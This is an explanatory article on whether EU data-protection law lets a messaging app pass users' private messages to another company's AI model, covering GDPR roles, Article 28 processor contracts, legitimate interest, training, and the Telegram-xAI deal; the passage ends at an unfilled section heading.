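# Is it legal under EU data-protection law for a messaging app to send private messages to another company's AI?

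## What happens to a message, and which rules apply

Many messaging apps now use large language models, a kind of AI that generates text in response to text, to summarise conversations, translate them or draft replies. The company that runs the messaging service ("the app") often does not own the model, so it may send private messages to the separate company whose model processes them ("the AI provider"). In the European Union, two laws mainly govern that transfer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers all kinds of personal data, and the older ePrivacy Directive (Directive 2002/58/EC) protects the confidentiality of communications. Neither has a provision written for AI in private chats, so whether a transfer is legal depends on how the general rules apply to that particular flow of data.

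### From Ben's phone to another company's model

Suppose Anna and Ben have been writing to each other for a week, and Ben has mentioned a hospital appointment, his sister's new address and a plan for Saturday. Anna asks the app to summarise the chat, and another company's model writes the summary. Anna is the user, because she invokes the feature. Ben is the correspondent. He hasn't agreed to this and probably doesn't know it is happening.

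Each of Ben's messages went from his phone to the app's servers and from there to Anna's phone. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, point out that every exchange passes through the platform, even though the two people seem to be writing to each other directly. The platform has access to everything they write unless extra protection prevents it.

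When Anna taps the button, her phone sends a request to the app's server, which assembles a prompt, the text that a model receives as input. The prompt contains an instruction to summarise and the messages themselves, usually with names and times, since the summary has to distinguish who wrote what. If Anna asks a question instead ("what did we decide about Saturday?"), the server may add older messages for context. The prompt can also include attachments, such as a photo, a PDF, or a voice message or its transcript. The AI provider's machines run the model on all of this and return a few sentences, which the app passes to Anna.

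Very little of this needs to happen on Anna's phone. Telegram's *AI features*, a reference page for programmers, describes a command that summarises a message. The command includes identifiers for the chat and the message, plus optional settings for language and tone, but not the message text, which Telegram's server can look up. (The command that rewrites a draft does include the text, since the user has not sent the draft yet.) The summary command covers only one message at a time, which is less than Anna wants, but a command for a whole chat could work the same way.

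The summary comes back within seconds, but copies can remain for much longer. The app may store the summary and a record of the request. The AI provider may log the prompt and the answer for billing or troubleshooting, and may keep a copy for a limited period to check for abuse. It may also keep the text to train later models. Which of these happens depends on the provider's terms and its contract with the app, and Anna can't see either from the chat window.

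Running a finished model on Anna's chat, which is called inference, does not change the model, and the provider could delete the prompt a moment after answering. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the text better, and the adjustment outlasts any deletion of the original file. *Large language models and data protection*, an explainer that the campaign group Privacy International published in August 2024, warns of "regurgitation", where a model outputs personal data that it took in earlier. That data may come from text that users typed in or that developers collected from the web. So if the provider only runs inference, Ben's hospital appointment passes through a computer and perhaps sits in a log. If the provider trains on the chat, the appointment might also turn up in a stranger's conversation. The risk is probably small for a detail that occurs once, but neither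 Ben nor the app can easily remove that risk after training.

### Why the server needs readable text

End-to-end encryption complicates the legal question because the app's servers can't read the messages. Ben's phone scrambles each message before sending it, the servers pass on the scrambled version, and only Anna's phone holds the secret key that turns it back into text. Knodel and colleagues stress how strong this guarantee is, since it covers anything someone could work out from a message as well as the message itself. An outsider should not be able to learn even a message's first letter or whether it contains a given word, and a summary reveals far more than that.

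An ordinary AI model on a server can't summarise encrypted text, so Anna's phone has to decrypt the chat and send the model a readable copy. This does not break the encryption between Ben and Anna, and Anna could always have shown the chat to a friend. But it lets a company read messages from Ben that it could not read before, and a button in the app makes this kind of sharing routine.

Many chats are not end-to-end encrypted. Mozilla notes in its privacy review of Telegram that text messages and files have this protection only if users choose the "secret chat" feature. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, summarises Telegram's privacy policy as saying that the company stores ordinary chats on its servers and secret chats only on users' devices. Telegram could therefore pass Ben's messages in an ordinary chat to an AI provider without using Anna's phone.

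### Four arrangements

In the example so far, Anna starts the transfer by pressing a button. The legal analysis depends on who starts the transfer and who chose the AI provider, and there are four common arrangements.

In the simplest case, the user calls an assistant inside the chat, as Anna does, and nothing is sent until she asks. Translation on Telegram works this way. According to the privacy policy that ConductAtlas reproduces, when users choose to translate messages, Telegram may share the text with Google or Microsoft. Bots from outside developers also fit this case. Telegram's *Standard Bot Privacy Policy* applies to every such bot whose developer has not published another policy, and it governs "solely the relationship between Developer and User". If Anna hands Ben's messages to a bot under this policy, Ben is not a party to the document that sets out what the developer may do with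 them.

The app can also run AI on chats by default, for example by summarising overnight messages. Anna then doesn't ask for any particular message to be processed, and she may never have chosen to use AI at all. Telegram moved some way towards this in December 2026, when its founder Pavel Durov announced automatic translation of private messages. For now only paying subscribers have the new features. Meduza's *The day has come* (2026) reports Durov's promise that people would not even know they were chatting with someone who speaks another language. A correspondent who doesn't notice the translation gets no hint that a model has processed the message.

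A third possibility is that the user connects an outside agent, a program that can operate the account for her. Telegram announced something close to this on the same occasion with Dictator, a voice-controlled assistant for Mac computers. It can go through a user's chats and write replies, according to Gangwar's *Telegram announces a News feed, Dictator AI, and auto-translated messages* (2026). Meduza adds that it runs in the user's own virtual machine (a walled-off computer simulated in software) and can use either local models or those of other companies. Qué!'s *Telegram estrena Dictator IA* (2026) describes it as working only locally, with the model the user already pays for. Both descriptions can be true only if "locally" refers to the program rather than the model. If the model that Anna pays for runs on its maker's servers, Ben's messages still leave her Mac. The connected agent differs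 from the other two arrangements in that Anna has a contract with the AI provider, while the app may have none. The agent can also reach every chat in the account, so it could send out messages from perhaps hundreds of people, including Ben.

Finally, the model can run on the phone or in sealed hardware, meaning server chips designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read what they process. Knodel and colleagues noted in March 2025 that Apple and Samsung had launched AI features able to process encrypted messages on the user's device. Telegram's *Cocoon* page describes a network that uses sealed hardware, in which owners of graphics processors rent out computing power for cryptocurrency. CyberInsider (2026) reported early in the year that open-source models on Cocoon had begun to summarise channel posts, and that Telegram says the user's input is never visible to the servers.

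Real products combine these arrangements. The same app may translate messages on request through one company, summarise them using sealed hardware and let users connect an agent of their choice, so knowing that "the app uses AI" is not enough to determine what happens to a message or which rules apply.

### The GDPR in plain words

The GDPR applies when someone processes personal data. Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whom the law calls the data subject. Ben's messages qualify because his name or number is attached to them. One of them is also personal data about his sister, who is not in the chat. Removing names from the prompt may not help much, because a hospital appointment and a street address can still identify people. Article 4(2) defines processing to cover almost anything done with data, including storing, consulting,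 transmitting and erasing it. Copying the chat into a prompt, sending the prompt, running the model on it and keeping a log are all processing, even if a step lasts only a second or nobody reads the text.

The law then assigns roles. A controller decides, alone or with others, why and how the data is processed (Article 4(7)), and has most of the duties. Two or more parties that decide together are joint controllers (Article 26). A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions, under a contract that must include the terms listed in Article 28. On the simplest reading of Anna's case, the app is the controller and the AI provider is its processor, but the roles depend on who actually decides, whatever the contract calls them. A provider that keeps the chat to improve its own model is using it for its own purpose, so it is no longer a processor for that part of the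 processing.

The GDPR uses "third party" more narrowly than everyday speech does, which can mislead people who read privacy notices. Article 4(10) excludes the data subject, the controller, the processor and the people who work under the direct authority of the controller or processor. An app could therefore truthfully promise, in the GDPR's terms, never to share messages with third parties while sending every message to an AI provider acting as its processor. The provider is still a "recipient" of the data, though, and the GDPR's information duties cover recipients or categories of recipients.

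Any processing needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1):

- the data subject has consented
- the processing is necessary for a contract with the data subject
- the law obliges the controller to do it
- it is necessary to protect someone's vital interests
- it is necessary for a public task
- it is necessary for a legitimate interest of the controller or a third party, and the data subject's interests and rights do not override that interest

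Legal obligations, vital interests and public tasks have little to do with summarising a chat. A contract might cover Anna's data, since she asked for the summary. It is much harder to apply a contract to Ben's data, because even if he has an account with the same app, the app can deliver his messages without summarising them for Anna. That leaves mainly consent and legitimate interest for Ben's data, and most of the disagreement over these features is about those two.

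A legal basis applies to a specific purpose, so a valid basis for the summary does not cover training. Privacy International said that legitimate interest is the only basis that could apply to training language models, and doubted that indiscriminate collection from the web could meet it. The group was writing mainly about scraped web pages, where a developer has no practical way to ask the writers for consent, whereas a messaging app can ask its own users. According to ConductAtlas's summary of its policy, Telegram relies on legitimate interests to process personal data.

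Besides having a legal basis, every controller must follow the principles in Article 5. Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent, which is difficult to achieve for Ben's data if only Anna's screen mentions AI. Purpose limitation bars the controller from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it collected the data. Data minimisation limits the controller to the data that the purpose requires, so using a year of messages to answer Anna's question about Saturday is hard to justify. The data must also be accurate, but a summary may report that Ben is ill when he was only visiting a patient. The controller must keep data secure, and in identifiable form for no longer than necessary. Article 5(2) also requires the controller to demonstrate that it follows these principles, which is difficult if it does not know what its AI provider stores.

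The ePrivacy Directive separately protects the confidentiality of communications, whether or not they contain personal data. Article 5(1) generally prohibits anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing communications without the consent of the users concerned. This raises the question of whether Ben must consent as well as Anna.

### The Telegram and xAI deal

On 28 May 2025 Durov announced that Telegram would build Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, into all its apps. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk’s Grok is coming to your Telegram chats* (2025), the partnership was to last one year and bring Telegram $300 million in cash and equity, plus half the revenue from xAI subscriptions sold through the app. Grok was due that summer, though some premium subscribers already had access, as TechRadar reported in *Telegram gets some AI integration but you may not love the source*.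 In a video, Durov showed that the wider version would answer questions from the search bar, write messages, summarise group chats and help moderate communities.

Musk replied publicly that "no deal has been signed". Durov then said the two sides had agreed in principle and that formalities were pending. The Kyiv Independent reported the exchange in *Durov announces Telegram's partnership with Musk's xAI*.

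The main public assurance about data came from Durov, who said xAI would have access only to what Telegram users explicitly shared with Grok in direct interactions, as Reuters reported in *Telegram, Musk-owned xAI partner to distribute Grok to messaging app’s users* (2025). This would have ruled out a wholesale transfer of chats, but it protects Ben much less. If Anna asks Grok to summarise their chat, she is explicitly sharing it in a direct interaction, including Ben's messages. The assurance also covered only access, not what xAI could do with the text once it had it. Verdict expected the partnership to give xAI valuable data for training its models. TechRadar assumed the same, but noted that neither company had given much detail on how Grok would handle user data or whether any of it would be used for training. No published contract term confirms or excludes these expectations.

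A company that hires a contractor to process data normally pays the contractor, but here xAI, the AI provider, was going to pay Telegram. This suggests that xAI expected to gain something from the arrangement, which could have been subscribers, data or both. Payment alone does not make a company a controller, but this payment would have been a reason to scrutinize any claim that xAI was merely carrying out Telegram's instructions.

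Telegram seems never to have released the full integration, though the evidence is thin. *Telegram Grok Bot*, a page about an unofficial bot, states that the official launch never became a working product, and there appears to be no reliable public account of how the talks ended. The announced year has since ended. In February 2026 Telegram added an explicit ban on scraping its platform for data to train or deploy AI, according to *Telegram prohibits collecting data for AI use* (Duong, 2026). The ban applies to users, businesses and outside services on the platform, but does not by itself determine what Telegram may agree with a chosen partner. Telegram's current documentation attributes its message summaries and AI editor to Cocoon and does not mention Grok.

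## The view that the AI provider is only a contractor

Apps commonly rent servers, buy spam filters and hire call centres, and they don't ask Ben for separate permission each time one of these contractors handles his data. One view is that the AI provider is another such contractor. The app decides to offer Anna a summary and pays the provider to produce it, which on this view makes the provider the app's processor.

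On this view, a processor acts on the controller's behalf (Article 4(8) GDPR), so its work is lawful if the controller has a legal basis for it. If the app may summarise Ben's messages, it needs no separate legal basis to send them to the provider, and the provider needs none of its own to run the model. Sending the messages is one step in the app's own processing, much like copying them to a server in a rented data centre.

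One might object that a rented server only stores messages, while a model has to read them. The GDPR doesn't draw that line, though. Call-centre staff read customers' files all day, and the call centre is still a processor if it uses the files only to serve the client that hired it. What matters is whose purpose the reading serves. CMS's *Using AI and responsibility for data privacy*, a law firm's guide, applies this test to AI. If the provider wants nothing from the data beyond its fee and treats the customer's instructions as binding, it is more likely a processor, and CMS describes this as the rule for software that a provider runs for its customers. Designing the model doesn't change the provider's role, since the maker of any software settles in advance how it will process data. (CMS makes that last point about models that customers run themselves, but it seems to hold for hosted models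 too.)

Ben's privacy might also be better protected if the provider is only a processor. A processor must follow instructions, delete the data when told to and submit to audits, whereas a controller can choose its own purposes and keep data for them if it has a legal basis.

The argument works only where the app chose the provider, so it doesn't cover an agent that Anna connects herself.

### What Article 28 requires, and what OpenAI offers

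Article 28 sets the conditions for using a processor. OpenAI, for example, tries to meet them for its business customers through its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026 and supplements a longer services agreement. OpenAI describes itself in the addendum as the customer's processor.

Before signing a contract, the app must check that the provider offers "sufficient guarantees" of appropriate technical and organisational measures (Article 28(1)). It can ask for security certificates, audit reports or answers to a questionnaire. The provider's reputation may be relevant, but the app needs evidence that it could show a regulator. It must also repeat the check from time to time.

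The two companies then need a written contract that describes the processing, including its purpose, its duration, the types of data and the categories of people concerned. OpenAI's standard description has little detail. The purpose is listed as performing the services, and the people concerned may include the customer's employees, customers, suppliers and end users. Ben fits one of these categories if he has an account with the app, but his sister, whose address he mentioned, may not. OpenAI also states that no sensitive data is intended for transfer unless a user includes it "unexpectedly in unstructured data". Private chats can be expected to include sensitive data such as hospital appointments, so a messaging app should probably negotiate its own description.

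Under Article 28(3)(a), the provider may process the data only on the app's documented instructions, except where EU or national law requires something else. The addendum, the services agreement and the settings the app selects together count as its instructions, so nobody at the app writes one for each summary. OpenAI therefore drafted most of the instructions it promises to follow. This is lawful, since a processor may sell a standard service, but the app has to approve the main features, such as which data the provider receives and how long it keeps them. If the app accepts the terms without reading them, they still count as its instructions, including any permission in the services agreement.

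Everyone who handles the data for the provider must be bound by a duty of confidentiality, and the provider must keep the data secure. OpenAI accepts both duties. The duty of confidentiality still allows for the possibility that some people may see the messages, but it forbids them to pass the messages on.

The provider must also help the app answer requests from people like Ben and deal with data breaches. If Ben writes to OpenAI directly, OpenAI will tell the app if the law allows it, and won't answer him unless the app authorises it in writing. He may well not know which company to write to.

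Article 28(3)(g) requires the provider to delete or return the data at the end of the service, whichever the app chooses. OpenAI promises to do this after the agreement ends, which could be years after Anna read her summary. Until then, the addendum sets no retention period and makes the app, as the customer, responsible for configuring retention and deletion. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026), last updated on 9 July 2026, identifies three contractors that are not involved when a customer uses "Zero Data Retention", including one that stores data and another that supplies a moderation platform. The app's settings therefore affect where Ben's messages go, and an app that never looks at them has a weak claim to be directing the processing.

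Finally, the provider must supply the information the app needs to demonstrate compliance, and must allow audits. OpenAI permits one audit a year, at the customer's expense, and may offer a summary of its audit reports instead where the law allows. A small app will usually get only the summary.

### The contractors behind the contractor

AI providers also hire contractors. A provider acting as a processor may use another processor (a sub-processor) only with written authorisation from the app, as controller. The authorisation can be general or specific to one company. If it is general, the provider must tell the app about changes and give it a chance to object. In either case, the provider must impose the same data-protection duties on the sub-processor and is liable to the app if the sub-processor doesn't meet them (Article 28(4)).

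OpenAI names 19 outside companies, 17 of which work on the API, the interface an app would use to send its prompts. They include cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and firms that provide customer support or moderate content. Not all of them receive every message; the support firms, for example, get customer data only if the customer shares it in a support case.

Denmark's data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree common guidance, how far down this chain a controller such as the app must look. The Board replied in October 2024 with *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)*. It concluded that the controller should always have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available, however low the risk. This includes each company's name, address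 and contact person, and a description of what it does with the data. One reason is that people have a right to know who received their data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2023 that a person who asks is, with narrow exceptions, entitled to the recipients' actual names, so the app generally can't just tell Ben that his messages went to "our technology partners".

The app must also verify that each company in the chain offers sufficient guarantees. This duty always applies, but the depth of the check depends on the risk. The EDPB says that sensitive data, for example, may call for stricter measures, and private chats contain a lot of it. The app may start from what its provider tells it, but should ask for more if the information looks incomplete or wrong. It doesn't have to collect every contract between the provider and its sub-processors, although it should check samples. The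 EDPB adds that contractual clauses alone can't prove that the promised measures are being carried out. The app ultimately decides whether to accept a sub-processor and is responsible for that decision.

OpenAI's terms only partly meet these demands. The public list gives names, places and purposes, but no street addresses or contact people for the outside firms, so the app would have to ask for those. OpenAI may announce a new sub-processor in a blog post, and emails only customers who subscribe to notifications. The EDPB expects the processor to actively flag changes to the controller, which a blog post hardly does if nobody at the app reads it. The app has 30 days to object. If the two sides find no solution, either can end the affected service, so in practice the right to object mostly lets the app stop using the service.

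The Board also considered contracts that let a processor depart from its instructions whenever "law" requires it, without limiting this to EU or national law. OpenAI's addendum has an exception of this kind, for any applicable law to which OpenAI is subject. Such wording doesn't automatically infringe Article 28, according to the EDPB, but it doesn't release the processor from its GDPR duties either, and a disclosure under foreign law doesn't become the app's own instruction because of it. (Sending data outside Europe raises further rules.)

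Regulators fine companies for failing to supervise their contractors. Belleflamme (2025), in *Roles and responsibilities of data controllers and data processors*, a lawyer's training slides, cites a €15 million German fine against Vodafone. Partner agencies that brokered contracts for Vodafone had misused customer data, and the regulator blamed the company's inadequate monitoring. A messaging app that doesn't supervise its AI provider could also be fined, even if their contract is perfect.

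### When the provider uses the messages for itself

So far the provider has done only what the app wants. If a processor breaks the GDPR by deciding for itself the purposes and means of processing, Article 28(10) treats it as a controller "in respect of that processing".

Lawyers disagree about how much of the processing this covers. CMS reports that some think a provider that uses the data for itself becomes the controller for all of the processing, because no company can be controller and processor at once. Others treat each purpose separately, so the provider would be a controller when it trains on Anna's chat but still a processor when it summarises the chat. The words "in respect of that processing" favour the second reading. On the first, stricter reading, a single clause allowing training would mean that the app discloses messages to another controller every time it sends a chat to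 be summarised.

The provider is most clearly a controller when it uses the messages to train a general model. It will sell that model to other customers, so the purpose is its own, and calling the training an "instruction" from the app doesn't change that. If the contract permits the training, the provider isn't disobeying the app, but the app is giving Ben's messages to another controller (or a joint controller, if the two companies decide on the training together). Each company then needs a legal basis for its part. If the app instead pays the provider to adapt a model for the app's use alone, the training can serve the app's purpose and the provider can remain a processor.

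If the contract forbids training and the provider secretly trains anyway, the app might escape a fine for the training itself. In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian Covid-19 app, the Court of Justice ruled, as Belleflamme summarises it, that regulators may fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes or in a manner incompatible with their arrangements. The messaging app could still have to answer for choosing the provider carelessly or failing to supervise it.

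OpenAI's current addendum doesn't mention training. It limits processing to "delivering the Services to Customer", and improving a model for everyone else hardly fits that description. Some apps expressly rule out training. The dating app Bumble, for example, states that OpenAI may not train on its data. An express ban is better than an inference from the word "delivering", particularly when the services agreement and the customer's own settings also count as instructions.

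"Product improvement" is vaguer and can cover quite different activities. A provider that looks through error logs because Anna's summaries keep coming back empty is working for the app, but one that compares millions of prompts to decide what to build next is working for itself, even though the app may eventually get a better product. CMS similarly says that the interest in continuously developing a model usually belongs to the provider alone. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) allowed processing to "provide or maintain the Services", and OpenAI has since removed "maintain" from the statement of purpose. The narrower wording slightly supports the contractor view, but it is weak evidence of any change in practice.

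Safety logs, which providers may keep to check prompts for abuse, are the hardest case. The contract database Law Insider, in *Common use of Processing Requirements Clause in Contracts*, reproduces an undated version of OpenAI's terms that treated "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" as part of the service that OpenAI provides on the customer's behalf. This position has some merit, because the app's operator wants the service to stay online and attackers to stay out, and the GDPR requires both companies to keep the data secure.

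But much abuse monitoring goes beyond security. In its sub-processor list, OpenAI describes moderation as the review of content that its models flag for violating OpenAI's own policies. Enforcing those policies looks like OpenAI's own purpose, at least unless the app has agreed in detail what the provider should look for and how long it may keep the results. The provider may have a valid legal basis for preventing abuse, but it would have to rely on that basis as a controller, not on the app's instructions, and tell people about the processing.

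The contractor view therefore holds for a provider that runs the model, returns the answer and keeps only what the app needs. It becomes less convincing with each further use the provider makes of the data. Belleflamme expects AI vendors to move from being processors towards being joint controllers, especially where they also use the data for training and refinement.

### People who read the conversations

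*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes including whole conversations. The contractors rate and criticise the chatbot's replies so that OpenAI can improve them. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that reviewers can see a summary of the chatbot's memory of the user, which sometimes shows where that person may live.

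It is unclear whether the prompts came only from consumer accounts or also from business ones, but the details mainly suggest consumer accounts. Cox writes about people who use ChatGPT as a therapist or a digital friend. A summary of the user's memories also suggests a ChatGPT account, since an app would normally send its prompts through the API. So the reporting is not evidence that contractors on this project read messages from other companies' apps.

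Project Lily does show what "improving the model" can involve. Its purpose matters under Article 28, because a processor may employ people to read data only if they are under a duty of confidentiality and the reading serves the customer. A provider that used an app's messages to improve its own models in this way would be acting as a controller, even if it had removed Ben's name.

Other AI companies besides OpenAI use human readers. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, this applies to users who opt in, and Google's Gemini carries a notice that people review some saved chats. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but that those on AI personalisation projects may access some of it.

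Business customers can't assume that only machines will see their data, either. OpenAI lists two outsourcing firms, TaskUs and Accenture, as moderators of content from the API and ChatGPT Business. For the Enterprise and Edu versions, the moderation it lists covers only GPTs, the customised chatbots that users build. OpenAI may share samples of flagged content with these firms, and says the moderation platform keeps the samples only during review. Suppose Anna's request for a summary includes a dark joke by Ben, and a model flags the joke as a threat. A moderator in the Philippines could then read it, even though the app has a business contract and has never allowed training.

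If the app plans to send messages to an AI provider, it can't leave the provider out of its privacy notice to Ben on the ground that the provider sees only text without names. Constantin points to the Court of Justice's September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, which held that a controller's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data and doesn't depend on whether the recipient can identify anyone.

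### The legal basis still has to come from the app

Even if the app has properly checked the provider, signed a detailed contract, banned training and listed every sub-processor, it still hasn't shown that it is allowed to summarise Ben's messages at all.

If the app owned the model and ran it on its own computers, there would be no hand-over and no processor, and Article 28 wouldn't apply. The app would still need one of the six legal bases in Article 6 to run Ben's messages through the model, because summarising them is a different purpose from delivering them. Hiring OpenAI to do the same work doesn't give the app a basis it would otherwise lack. If the app already has a basis, a proper Article 28 contract lets it use an outside company without finding another.

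The comparison with a rented server is accurate in a limited sense. Renting a server needs no separate legal basis because the app already has one for whatever it does on the server. The app delivers messages because Anna and Ben both asked it to, but only Anna asked for the summary. The comparison is weaker still with end-to-end encryption, because the app had no readable messages to give a contractor before it added the AI feature.

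The EDPB also treats the two questions separately. A controller that has verified its processors as Article 28(1) requires may still be responsible for processing that breaks other rules, including the requirement to have a legal basis. The ePrivacy Directive's consent rule also applies, and a contract between the app and the AI provider does not provide Anna's or Ben's consent.

OpenAI leaves this problem to its customers, who guarantee in the addendum that they have given all necessary notices and hold all the rights, consents and authorisations that data-protection law requires for sharing the data. An app that signs without a legal basis for sharing Ben's messages therefore breaches its contract with OpenAI as well as the GDPR.

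## The view that legitimate interest is enough

The app needs a legal basis for running Ben's messages through a model, even if it has a careful contract with the AI provider. Companies that build or use AI often claim legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) GDPR as that basis. If it covers the summary, the GDPR doesn't require the app to get consent from Ben, or even from Anna. An AI provider that acts as a controller, for example because it trains on the chat, could also rely on its own legitimate interest.

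Supporters of this view point out that Article 6 lists six legal bases without ranking them. The lawyer Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, complains that companies too often seek consent almost by reflex, although the conditions for it are strict and people can always withdraw it. Consent is also harder to get in a group chat. Anna can consent in a second, but in a group of forty people the app would have to ask everyone before summarising messages that Anna has every right to read. If even one member refused or never answered, the summary would have gaps. Under legitimate interest, the company may go ahead without asking, but it must be able to prove that the use is necessary and that the interests and rights of the people it didn't ask don't outweigh its own interest.

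### The three steps

The main guidance on this proof is the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which deal with legitimate interest alone. The Board adopted the final version on 10 November 2026. It agrees that legitimate interest is not a "last resort", but warns companies not to choose it automatically or because it looks less constraining than the alternatives. A controller must meet three conditions, and failing any one of them rules out this legal basis:

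1. The controller or a third party pursues a legitimate interest. The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective".
2. The processing is necessary for that interest. It isn't necessary if the controller could reasonably achieve the same thing just as effectively by means that restrict people's rights less.
3. The data subject's interests, rights and freedoms don't take precedence. The controller has to weigh the two sides in the specific circumstances, including the effect on the person and what that person could reasonably expect.

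The controller should make this assessment before the processing starts, and document it. Citing the Court of Justice, the EDPB added in its 2024 draft of the same guidelines that the controller bears the burden of proof and must assess each purpose separately. So an app can't use a single assessment for "AI features" to cover both summarising and training.

The Board also distinguishes an interest from a purpose. The purpose is the specific reason for processing the data, which here is to produce a summary. The interest is the broader benefit somebody gets from the processing, such as a service that more people will pay for.

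The Board had already applied the three steps to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Ireland's data-protection authority had asked for the opinion because the national authorities had no common position on AI models. The Board listed what authorities should consider when a company relies on legitimate interest to develop or use a model, but it didn't approve or forbid any product.

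### Summarising Anna's chat

For inference, the app should have little trouble showing a legitimate interest. It has a commercial interest in offering a feature that people like. The Court of Justice accepted in October 2024 that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it is lawful, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold members' data to sponsors. According to Wery, the final guidelines recognise commercial interests more clearly than the draft did, though they don't give every legitimate interest the same weight.

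The app can also rely on Anna's interest in finding out what 200 messages contain without reading them all. For Ben's data, Anna will normally count as a third party even in the GDPR's narrow sense. Her interest probably helps the app's case more than the app's own interest does, because wanting to follow one's own conversations seems weightier than wanting to sell subscriptions.

Necessity is harder to show, because the app must justify sending Ben's messages to another company as well as summarising them. If a model on Anna's phone could write an equally good summary, the app wouldn't need the outside provider. But the alternative has to work "just as effectively", and a small model on an old phone may take a minute and get Saturday's plan wrong. Small models are improving, though, so an app that answered this question two years ago should look at it again.

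Even an app that needs an outside model doesn't need to send it everything. It could send only the unread messages, replace names with labels such as "Person 1" and restore them on Anna's phone, and leave out attachments unless she asks about them. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB tells authorities to pay particular attention to the amount of personal data. An app that sends a year of messages to summarise one evening would probably fail this step, even if it had a good interest.

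Most of the disagreement is about the balance. Supporters say the summary hardly affects Ben. Anna already has his messages, and the summary goes only to her. If the provider deletes the prompt after answering and nobody there reads it, then no one learns anything about Ben that he didn't choose to tell Anna. Ben may even benefit, because Anna answers him sooner.

His reasonable expectations count on the other side. The EDPB lists circumstances that bear on them, including these:

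- whether the data was publicly available
- what relationship the person has with the controller
- the nature of the service and the context in which the controller collected the data
- the privacy settings that the source of the data offers
- the potential further uses of the model

Nearly all of these favour Ben. He wrote to one person, in a service for private messages, and may have picked the app for its encryption. He has no relationship with the AI provider. He presumably accepts that Anna might show the chat to a friend, but that doesn't mean he expects the app to give a copy to a technology company. A notice can change what people expect, but Ben won't see one that appears only on Anna's screen. A visible line in the chat itself ("Anna uses AI summaries") would help the app's case more.

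The app's operator often doesn't know whose interests it is weighing. Article 6(1)(f) gives particular protection to children, and Anna may be chatting with a fourteen-year-old cousin. Ben's hospital appointment is health data, which Article 9 protects separately, so legitimate interest alone isn't enough to justify processing it.

If the balance goes against the app, it can add measures that reduce the effect on Ben and then weigh the two sides again. In Opinion 28/2024 the Board warned companies not to confuse these mitigating measures with what the GDPR already requires. On that approach, signing an Article 28 contract or securing its servers would not count as mitigation. A setting that lets Ben keep his messages out of all AI features without giving a reason might count, as might excluding messages he has set to disappear.

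The final guidelines may be more generous. Wery reads them as requiring controllers to count the benefits of the processing and the safeguards that the GDPR already imposes. A small change of wording supports this reading. The executive summary of the EDPB's draft listed "additional safeguards" as a factor, whereas the final version lists "(additional) measures". The two approaches may be compatible. Ordinary security reduces the harm that Ben might suffer, so it makes sense to count it when estimating the effect on him. But if his interests still override the company's after that, the company needs to offer something beyond ordinary security.

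An app that summarises ordinary messages at Anna's request has a fairly good case under Article 6(1)(f), provided that it sends little, keeps nothing and gives Ben a real way to refuse. The case is weaker if the app summarises every chat by default. Anna's interest is partly hypothetical, since she might never have wanted most of the summaries. The app could also simply wait until she taps a button, which would be less intrusive and almost as effective.

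Legitimate interest also provides a legal basis only under the GDPR. The Board noted in the draft that its guidelines do not affect the application of the ePrivacy Directive, and Article 5(1) of that directive has no exception for legitimate interests. An app could therefore pass all three steps and still need consent under the directive.

### Training on the same messages

To establish its interest, a provider that wants to train on Anna's chat can cite the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, which says that a legitimate interest in developing a model may include "developing the service of a conversational agent to assist users". An assistant that summarises chats fits this description well. But the example only illustrates the first step of the test, and the provider must still pass the other two. The interest must also be real and present, so storing messages because some future model might benefit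 from them is too speculative to qualify.

To establish necessity, the provider has to show that it needs the messages for its own aim of building a better model. It can't rely on Anna's summary, because the model can already write that without training on her chat. It could argue that people write to their friends in ways that public web pages don't capture, with half-sentences, private jokes and two languages in one line, and that models handle such text badly unless they have been trained on it.

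This may well be true, but the provider would also have to explain why it couldn't get the same improvement from invented conversations, volunteers, or users' ratings of the summaries. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), released for public consultation in July, recommend that developers consider synthetic data before they collect personal data. They also recommend that developers filter the data after collection and, where feasible, replace, anonymise or pseudonymise it. The guidelines are about web pages, but it would be odd if a developer owed less care to private chats.

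Training an AI on the messages shifts the balance much further against the provider than producing a summary does. It serves the provider and its other customers, while Anna and Ben gain little. Its effects also last, since the provider can't easily remove the messages from the model. Article 21 of the GDPR lets Ben object to processing based on legitimate interest, but an objection after training would therefore be of little use. He would have to object beforehand, and he probably doesn't know that his messages will be used for training.

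The Court of Justice also doubted a similar argument in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023). It accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest, but found it doubtful that this interest could override users' rights there, given the scale of the processing, its significant impact and that users couldn't reasonably expect it. Although the case concerned data that Meta gathered about its users outside Facebook, not language-model training, Ben has at least as much reason to be surprised as those users had.

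The provider's best reply is to make the effect on Ben very small. It could remove names, numbers and addresses, use a small sample, announce the training weeks in advance, and test whether the finished model repeats anything from the chats. These measures would help, and enough of them might persuade a regulator. But the EDPB also suggests in its scraping guidelines that developers exclude websites that structurally contain certain types of data. Private chats as a whole look like such a source, because people use them to discuss illness, sex, money and other people's secrets.

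So legitimate interest is a plausible basis for training on the instructions Anna knowingly sends to the AI assistant, but a weak one for training on Ben's messages to her.

### Using a model that someone else trained unlawfully

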